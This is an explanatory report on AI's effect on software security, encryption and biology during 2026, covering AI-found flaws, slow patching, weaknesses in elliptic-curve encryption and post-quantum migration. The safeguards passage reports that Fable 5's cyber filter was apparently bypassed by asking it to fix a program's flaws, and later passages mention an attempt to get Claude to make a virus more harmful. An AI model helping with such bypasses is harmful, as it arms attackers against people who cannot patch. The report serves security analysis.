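After finding a flaw, an attacker has to develop an exploit, a reliable way of using it to steal data or take control. A defender who finds the same flaw reports it privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the program's code. They confirm the flaw, write a patch to correct it and publish a new version. Each machine stays vulnerable until its owner installs that version.

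People who find a software flaw usually keep the details secret at first. Under the convention described in Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), they publish the details 90 days after discovering the flaw. If a patch comes out within those 90 days, they publish about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

Finding flaws and writing patches are the tasks AI speeds up most. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Companies that used a later model, Opus 4.7, on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

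AI helps much less with installing patches. A hospital has to check that an update doesn't break its other software, then find a time to restart machines that staff use day and night. Meanwhile, attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw, and GLM-5.3 has already worked out Firefox flaws from such clues. Suppose users take 30 days to install a patch. Attackers who need 40 days to build an exploit from it are too late, but if AI cuts that to two days, they have four weeks to attack.

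### Why extra effort may help attackers first

Whether AI favours attack or defence may depend on how heavily both sides use it. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit once investment is high enough. This pattern appears in the paper's simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks.

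A small example shows how it works for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find a share f of them, and defenders instantly patch all the flaws they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they found it, which has probability f, and defenders missed it, which has probability 1 − f. The chance that they have at least one usable flaw is

*1 − (1 − f(1 − f))^100*

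| Share each side finds | Usable flaws attackers have, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When attackers and defenders both find few software flaws, extra effort mostly gives attackers flaws that defenders have missed. When both find nearly all of them, defenders have already patched almost every flaw the attackers discover. But defenders benefit only at very high discovery rates. The chance that attackers have a usable flaw stays above 50% until each side finds more than 99.3% of all flaws.

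The most important assumption is that users install patches instantly. If both sides find 99.9% of the flaws but users install only 99% of the patches in time, the chance of a usable flaw rises from 10% to 67%. If they install only 90% in time, it is nearly 100%. Better discovery doesn't protect users much unless installation speeds up as well.

The example also assumes that both sides search equally well. If attackers find 10% of the flaws and defenders find 99%, the chance is only about 10%, compared with nearly 100% if both find 10%. A head start for defenders is therefore valuable. The searches also aren't independent, because two people using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side gets the model first. The number of flaws isn't fixed either, because new code brings new mistakes.

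*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the favourable end of the curve matters only if companies invest in defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether an overall verdict would be very useful. The balance can refer to the damage attacks cause, their difficulty or the incentive to launch them, and the goal is to help defenders whichever side it favours.

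### A head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to create such a head start by letting selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. It kept the model from the public because it could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of April 7, names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of it and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

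One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and lay in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user account. Maintainers have patched all of these flaws.

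By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Reproducing, reporting and patching the flaws now took longer than finding them. The maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, had to write the patches. They were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of this work. On November 2 they stood as follows:

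| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

In November, only about one in eight of the reported flaws had a known patch. In May, 75 out of 530 serious flaws had one, or one in seven, so the share does not seem to have improved, although the November figures include minor flaws. Anthropic also reported in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can only include flaws that already had a patch, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

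The true share of flaws patched may be somewhat higher than one in eight. Anthropic forwarded 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some may be false alarms. Other reports were only days old, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release the fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws in the early results had a patch, that something about the data seemed fishy, and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic now publishes the details of a flaw once its secrecy period ends. Until then it posts a hash, a short code calculated from the record of the flaw that outsiders can later use to check that nobody has altered the record. This answers part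 of Schneier's complaint, but the shortage of patches is real.

The head start was also short. On June 2, Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro came out five months later, on November 4, and AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. Two days before Kimi's release, seven in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

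### Releasing the capability with safeguards

On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with safeguards that block dangerous requests about cyberattacks or pass them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers spent thousands of hours trying to get around these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that disables them for a wide range of requests. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, so it also monitored use and kept customers' data for 30 days to help investigate attacks.

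Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It believed the government had learned that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, essentially by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. This is Anthropic's account, based on evidence it received only verbally.

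If the account is right, the dispute shows why it is hard to design safeguards for a dual-use skill. Defenders make the same request every day, so a filter that blocks it takes a useful tool from them. But allowing the request also helps attackers, because every flaw the model fixes in one copy of a program still exists in all the other copies.

The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) reports that the restored model would pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the weaker Opus 4.8. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access with fewer blocks for security professionals who apply and qualify. This scheme eases the problem for security firms, but a volunteer who maintains one small program has to know about it and apply.

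### A clear jump in exploits, a less certain one in discovery

Since Anthropic sells these models, its claims need outside evidence. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests into a single index. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

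Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally capable. Epoch AI attributed this view partly to an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to tests that were too easy to separate the models. The version that partners received did much better. For example, it completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

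It is less clear that Mythos Preview is much better than older models at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 2.4 times as many serious flaws in April as in an average month of 2025, and 3.6 times as many in May. But they had started spending far more on finding flaws, so older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. The security startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

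The strongest counterexample is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there was probably little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in discovery comes more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That still saves a lot of time for maintainers, who have little to spare.

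If publicly available models were already good at finding flaws, restricting the release of Mythos Preview mainly delayed attackers' ability to exploit the flaws they found.

OpenAI was the next company to report a model of this kind. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, it said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "Critical" cyber capabilities, its highest risk level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

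OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" these abilities is much weaker than a finding that Astra has them. The company reached this conclusion after a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor the model's reasoning for risky actions. It also said that Astra had played no part in the exploitation of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The announcement gave outsiders some warning before the model was available, but not the details they would need to fix anything.

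### When an old bug becomes dangerous

In October 2026, AI turned a known but apparently harmless problem in PHP, a programming language that runs on some 70% of websites, into an emergency. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, which nobody fixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to build working exploits. Leaving the bugs alone was reasonable in 2024, but better tools had made it dangerous two years later. Other projects probably have lists of similar bugs.

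On October 21, PHP's maintainers published fixes for two critical flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day. *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted exploit on October 17. Amazon could not tell whether it would have worked. If the attempt was serious, secrecy was already failing, because someone had either found the flaws independently or learned about them early.

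Attacks followed within a week of the fixes. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers with links to China hit targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls, devices that control the traffic into a network.

Even so, defenders largely averted the mass hacks that many had feared, according to Whittaker. PHP2Shell is evidence that defenders can react in days when a flaw is famous and they are willing to shut websites down, but they could hardly respond this way to each of the thousands of flaws on Anthropic's list.

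### Proving that a program cannot crash

A more lasting defence would be to remove whole classes of flaws before anyone installs the software. Ordinary testing cannot guarantee this because there are too many possible inputs to try. A file of just 100 bytes can have about 10^241 different contents, which helps explain why five million test runs missed the flaw in FFmpeg. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves correctly for every input of a given kind. The drawback has been the labour required. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years.

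In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). No person could read that much, but a separate program checks every step. People still have to make sure that the statement proved is the one they care about.

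Claude's proofs are fairly narrow. The researchers started from 239 existing tests that feed random data into the libraries to see whether they crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, for each test, the proof rules out a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input below 64 megabytes. The guarantee doesn't extend to programs that use a library in ways the test doesn't cover.

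The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of chip that few servers use. They also rely on a mathematical model of the chip and the Linux system around it. Compiling the same library for an ordinary server chip produces different instructions, so the proofs don't guarantee that the server version is correct. They are still good evidence that it is, since most mistakes are in the code the two versions share.

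Many dangerous flaws don't cause crashes. Anthropic's list includes a critical one in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let outsiders skip the login and become administrators. A program can run smoothly while letting this happen. To rule out such a flaw, someone first has to write down exactly who is allowed to do what, which is often harder to state than "the program does not crash".

Within those limits, proofs change the contest more than faster searching does. In the example with 100 flaws, defenders had to find more than 99% of them before the odds turned in their favour. If a proof rules out memory errors in part of a program, attackers gain nothing by searching harder for them there. Because verification used to cost so much, this defence was probably impractical for almost all software until AI could write the proofs.

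### Who cannot patch quickly

A patch or a proven library protects only those who install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches promptly. Some spend little on security because they assume attackers will not bother with them.

That assumption gets weaker as attacks get cheaper. Suppose a clinic would pay a ransom of $2,000, but breaking in would take a skilled attacker a week of work worth $5,000. The clinic is safe because the attack would lose money. AISI's long test runs with GLM-5.2 cost $46 each. If an automated attack cost the same, a criminal could fail 40 times, succeed on the next attempt, and still make a profit.

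Some organisations don't know what they have to patch. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted PHP Research Uncovers Flaws as Maintainers Triage Reports* (2026) reports that after PHP2Shell, the US cybersecurity agency CISA urged organisations to inventory their PHP systems and patch them immediately, starting with those connected to the internet. A bank may already have such an inventory, but a small firm that hired a contractor to build its website years ago may not know that the site uses PHP.

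Devices are even harder to patch. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let attackers convincingly fake a bank's website. The flaw was a programming mistake, not a weakness in the encryption itself, and the maintainers have fixed it. But the owner of a router or an industrial controller gets the fix only if the manufacturer includes it in an update. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the device or gone out of business, the owner usually has to replace the device or disconnect it from the network.

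## Breaking and replacing encryption

The flaw in wolfSSL was a mistake in one library, and a patch fixed it. A mathematical weakness in a cipher, a method of scrambling messages, affects every program that uses the cipher, however well the program is written. Users have to switch to a different cipher, and messages an eavesdropper recorded before the switch remain vulnerable.

### How RSA depends on factoring

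With traditional encryption, two people must agree on a secret key before they can exchange secret messages. That is impractical for a customer and an online shop that have never met. In public-key encryption, the shop has two keys. It publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other secret, which decrypts it. Browsers normally use public-key methods only to agree on a fresh shared key, and then encrypt the rest of the exchange with a faster cipher. Related methods produce digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker.

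Three researchers published RSA, the first fully practical system of this kind, in 1978. Suppose the shop picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, a customer calculates 4^3 = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The shop calculates 31^7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4.

The shop's secret is the exponent 7, which it worked out from the primes. It multiplied 3 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 20, then looked for a number that, when multiplied by the public exponent 3 and divided by 20, leaves a remainder of 1. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 × 11 can calculate the 7 the same way. RSA-2048 replaces 33 with a number of 2,048 binary digits, or bits (617 decimal digits), and nobody has published a practical way to find the prime factors of such a number.

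Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, notes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that people have studied factoring for about 350 years. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so people trust RSA because everyone who has tried to find a fast method has failed. In September, Pimpale warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) that AI might overturn assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring.

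### Faster machines and better methods

The obvious way to factor a number is trial division, which tries every possible divisor up to the number's square root. For a number of 829 bits, this could take more than 10^124 steps, which no conceivable computer could finish. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues factored a number of that size, a record at the time, using the general number field sieve, the best published method for large numbers. They spread the work over many processor cores, and a single core would have needed about 2,700 years to do it.

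Without its lower-order terms, the standard formula for the cost of factoring a number N with this sieve is

*cost ≈ e^(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))*

The exponent is 54.8 for the 829-bit number and 81.0 for RSA-2048, so RSA-2048 is about e^26.2, or 2 × 10^11, times as hard to factor. If an attacker's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as the total power of newly sold AI chips does, it would take nearly 30 years to grow by that factor.

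A better method could immediately close much of the gap. A special version of the sieve, which works only for numbers of a convenient form, has a constant of 1.526 instead of 1.923. If someone achieved the same constant for RSA numbers, RSA-2048 would be only about 13,000 times as hard as the 2020 record, and the same growth in computing would close the gap in about ten years. A larger improvement could close it at once. These figures are rough because the dropped terms matter and the sieve needs a huge amount of memory. Still, AI threatens encryption much more through new mathematics than through larger clusters.

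In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that could factor large numbers fast enough to break RSA, but it needs a quantum computer far larger than any known to exist. It would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer alternative to RSA. Elliptic curves give the same security with much smaller keys and are now the default in web browsers and smartphones, according to *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026). The keys can be small because nobody has published anything like the number field sieve for well-chosen curves.

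### A week of warnings

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found with AI, on some of the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. According to Bellovin, the attack has little practical relevance without a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. The warnings that followed were about other findings, which the companies had disclosed only privately.

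On December 2 the NSA told operators of the government's classified and military networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, encryption built on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agency also told them to find and remove several methods common on the internet. Where they could not yet switch, they could use larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other offices reassured the general public.

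Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the guidance the same day, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They gave no technical details. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that the company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal".

The next day, The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in recent weeks to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it.

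On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies described the weaknesses as mathematical and said they had promptly reported them to the government. They restricted access to the findings and announced more safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but didn't mention a pause.

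Reuters then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. On December 8, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (*NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett, 2026).

### Which encryption is weaker

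No official statement names the affected ciphers. Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, offers the most detailed guess in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He noticed that the NSA's list of methods to look for includes the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, and concluded that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also expects the attack to work on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a large quantum computer to run it.

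The list is weaker evidence than it looks. As Matishak and Martin point out, the NSA had never approved any of the listed methods for national security systems, so it may have just repeated its old rules. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports one other hint, that Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken P-256, a very common 256-bit curve.

Cryptographers call a cipher "broken" if any attack on it is much faster than its design allows. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be 270 million times as fast, and cryptographers would abandon the curve. But even if each step took only one operation, Colossus 2 would need more than 36 years to finish at its peak speed, so nobody could immediately use the attack to steal from bank accounts.

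There are only reports and inferences about whether RSA-2048 has been broken. Faisal's summary of the New York Times story states that nobody has broken it. Bellovin infers from the NSA's acceptance of larger RSA keys that AI has probably made no progress on factoring, and Valsorda notes that the agency tolerates 2,048-bit keys in some old systems. Prince, who has had a briefing, advised administrators to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. None of these accounts gives a cipher, a key size and a cost, all of which are needed to judge the danger.

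The evidence that the new standards are safe is better but also incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI state that their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. NIST also expressed confidence in the standards after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian thinks NIST was referring to the published attack of November 30. If so, NIST has not yet publicly judged the private findings.

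### What the new standards do differently

NIST released its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. The NSA relies on two of them for general use, ML-KEM for agreeing on a shared key and ML-DSA for digital signatures. The security of both depends on how hard it is to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

The basic idea also works with ordinary equations. Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 5, and the public key is two equations, 4x + y = 17 and 2x + 3y = 21. Anyone can solve them. If the owner first adds small random errors and publishes 18 and 20 instead, the solution becomes x = 3.4 and y = 4.4, which rounds to the wrong pair. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors grow at every step of solving the equations until they hide the answer. Real schemes also keep only remainders after division, so a nearly correct guess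 gives no clue to the right answer. The owner, who knows the secret, can subtract its contribution and remove the small errors by rounding.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep their keys short by generating their equations from a pattern, which makes their lattices "structured". An attacker might exploit the pattern, so Anthropic's published attack is interesting even though it would take an impractical amount of computation. Anthropic wrote that the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Schemes without the pattern exist, but FrodoKEM, the best known, has public keys more than ten times as large.

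NIST is also working on backup algorithms, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. If an organisation replaces RSA with ML-KEM in a way that is hard to change, it may have to repeat the whole effort. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) therefore treats agility, the ability to swap algorithms, as the real measure of readiness.

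### Finding, replacing and testing old encryption

R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) describes the NSA's six-step plan, which begins with an inventory. Operators record which algorithms each system uses to agree on keys, sign data and prove its identity. This is slow because encryption is often hidden in purchased software, payment terminals and industrial controllers whose owners never chose an algorithm.

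Valsorda recommends replacing key agreement first, since recorded traffic is already at risk. Browsers and servers can use a hybrid, which runs an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM together and combines the results. An attacker then has to break both. The NSA used to discourage hybrids but now accepts this one, which Valsorda takes as a sign of haste.

Signatures are harder to replace. A computer trusts a website because a chain of signatures leads back to a key on a short list that the computer's manufacturer installed. If any key on the list uses a broken method, an attacker can forge signatures with it, so the new signatures protect the computer only after every vulnerable key is gone. Devices that cannot update the list may need new hardware.

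Every change also needs testing. The hybrid's ML-KEM public key takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for the elliptic-curve key, and old network equipment sometimes drops the larger messages. Soghoian fears that without the years of planning that went into the Y2K upgrade, hurried changes will take important systems offline. A hospital with limited staff has to weigh this work against patching ordinary software flaws, which criminals can exploit today.

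The official deadlines from before December allow years for most of it:

| Systems | Change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | January 1, 2027 |
| High-value and high-impact US federal systems | Key agreement | 2030 |
| High-value and high-impact US federal systems | Digital signatures | 2031 |
| All US federal and national security systems | Full migration | 2035 |
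| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems (set in December) | Full migration | First half of 2027 |

The 2030 and 2031 deadlines come from an executive order of June 2026, which Matishak and Martin summarise. *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists the deadlines for national security systems. NIST plans to publish a faster timetable soon, according to Soghoian.

The two companies aim to finish about eight years before the government's final deadline. Their target is a poor guide to how fast others can move, because they run fairly new software, employ many skilled engineers and can use AI to rewrite code, whereas a water company may have controllers that are 20 years old. The early target is better evidence of how seriously the companies take their own findings, although a company that sells AI as a security tool also benefits from being seen to move first.

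### When recorded traffic becomes readable

Waiting for proof of a practical attack would be too late for some data. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Data are exposed if

*years they must stay secret + years of migration > years until the cipher breaks*

Unlike the readiness inequality, this also counts how long the information must stay secret. This matters because a spy can record encrypted traffic now, store it cheaply and decrypt it when a method becomes available. The NSA says adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic.

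Suppose a clinic sends genetic test results that must stay secret for 20 years. It starts migrating to a new cipher in December 2026 and finishes four years later. The old cipher is broken in December 2038, 12 years after the migration began. The data are exposed because the secrecy period plus the migration time (20 + 4 years) is longer than the 12 years until the break. Results sent just before the migration ends should stay secret until December 2050, but a spy who recorded them can read them 12 years earlier.

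If the clinic migrated instantly, it would protect everything it sent from then on, but no later upgrade can protect traffic that someone has already recorded. In 2038, the spy could still read results the clinic sent in November 2026, which should stay secret until 2046.

Faster migration helps more with secrets that expire soon. For example, payment details that matter for three years are safe if migration takes four years and the encryption is broken in 12, because 3 + 4 is less than 12. If an AI discovery cuts the 12 years to five, the details are exposed. Cutting the migration to a year and a half makes them safe again, since 3 + 1.5 is less than 5.

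The third number is the hardest to estimate, and it differs between attackers. If an attack costs a billion dollars per key, an intelligence service might use it on a foreign ministry but not on a clinic. Bellovin notes that defenders' needs differ too. The NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while he does not worry about who might read his Amazon purchases by then. The first number hardly matters for signatures, because nobody can forge a signature until the method breaks. Signature users only need to finish migrating before then, though migrating a device with a fixed signature key may take as long as the device lasts.

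### Whether to keep looking for weaknesses

The case for a pause is stronger in cryptography than in most research because replacing encryption takes so long. A new attack may fit into a few pages of mathematics, so it is easier to steal than an AI model. Once it leaks, nobody can recall it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to crack encryption. If that happened halfway through the move to new encryption, the research would have created the danger it was meant to prevent.

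The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing or pausing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) proposes that laboratories tell governments and cryptographers about dangerous results and allow time for repairs. She argues that a pause would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses, because there is no reason to assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. She also argues that people can trust a cipher only if it has survived serious attacks, and that AI can help design stronger ones. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view is common among cryptographers.

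How much a pause by American companies would help depends on how soon somebody else would make the same discovery. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, while migration takes years. If mathematical ability spreads at a similar rate, a pause would give defenders only a small part of the time they need. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which also suggests that a third could. A pause would help more if the discoveries depend on very large clusters or on unreleased models far ahead of the rest, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

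It may also matter which research stops. Once researchers know that a cipher is weaker than expected, defenders have enough reason to replace it. Turning the weakness into a practical attack would help thieves more than defenders. But without further work, nobody can estimate how many years are left in Mosca's inequality, or tell whether the larger curves and RSA keys that the NSA offers as stopgaps have the same weakness. A small, well-guarded team could do that work, which is close to what the NSA reportedly asked for.

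The remaining dispute is over who controls such a team and who learns its results. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the agency is considering mandatory security clearances and limits on what commercial AI users can do. Soghoian objects that the agency, which breaks encryption as well as protecting it, would also get a "first look" at new findings. He would have NIST speak for the government and let independent cryptographers receive briefings and speak publicly. For now, an administrator with some systems on RSA and others on P-256 has to guess which to replace first.

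## Biological research that can cure or harm

Computing has made the search for promising molecules much faster, for medicine and potentially for weapons, but it has shortened the laboratory work far less. A biological design has to work in living cells, and people usually find out whether it does by making and testing it. By contrast, someone who steals a practical attack on a cipher needs only a computer to use it.

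### Predicting and designing proteins

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Each is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment could take years. DeepMind trained its AlphaFold model to predict shapes, using the roughly 170,000 that researchers had already worked out. The model also uses related proteins in other species. If the amino acid at position 12 tends to differ between species whenever the one at position 80 does, the two probably touch in the folded protein. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

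Other models produce new sequences. *Design of highly functional genome editors*, a 2024 preprint, describes language models trained on more than a million examples of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists have turned into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. One of the resulting designs edited human DNA. Jennifer Doudna's laboratory started with the shape of a small DNA-cutting enzyme and designed very different sequences that should fold into it. According to Palmgren's *AI Redesigns Minimal CRISPR Nucleases* (2026), some of the new enzymes matched or beat the natural one in bacterial, plant and human cells.

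General-purpose agents can now operate such specialised models. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes an experiment in which Claude designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a target as many drugs do, and reports that it did so as well as leading human experts, and sometimes better. Engineers used to need months per target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude had up to 12,500 H100-hours for a 48-hour session, or about 260 chips running nonstop. Chips are not the bottleneck here, since Colossus 2 could supply that much computing in 40 seconds, while testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

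### A search with 950 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its agents had found a new enzyme system in existing DNA data (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). About 950 agents had searched for 21 hours, which is roughly as many hours in total as one person works in ten years. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

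One system, from viruses that infect bacteria, combines a known enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble those in which CRISPR stores its targeting instructions. In laboratory tests, cells copied the repeats into short RNA molecules during an infection, so the repeats probably have a function, but nobody knows what it is. There is no evidence that the system can edit genes.

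Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says he had already described the same pattern in unpublished doctoral work and kept drafts on a private Claude account. Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Other biologists objected that finding an odd cluster of genes is often easy, and that the discovery comes from working out what the cluster does.

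The dispute also bears on how easily others could repeat such a search. Anyone with a similar model could do so if Claude needed only a broad instruction, but fewer people could if it depended on the senior molecular biologists who make up four of the preprint's six authors, because such expertise is still scarce. Agents also make mistakes that a non-expert might miss. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* gives the example of an agent that takes coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, which can invalidate everything that follows.

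### Why a filter cannot easily tell cure from harm

Blocking a disease and causing one require some of the same knowledge. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* uses this example to explain why someone with bad intentions can pass off a dangerous project as ordinary research. Anthropic has already seen attempts, including one reported by the broadcaster WDBO in which someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful.

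A strict filter hinders a lot of legitimate biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Biomedical researchers can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

Filters also fail for mundane reasons. Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 until the company closed the gap in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

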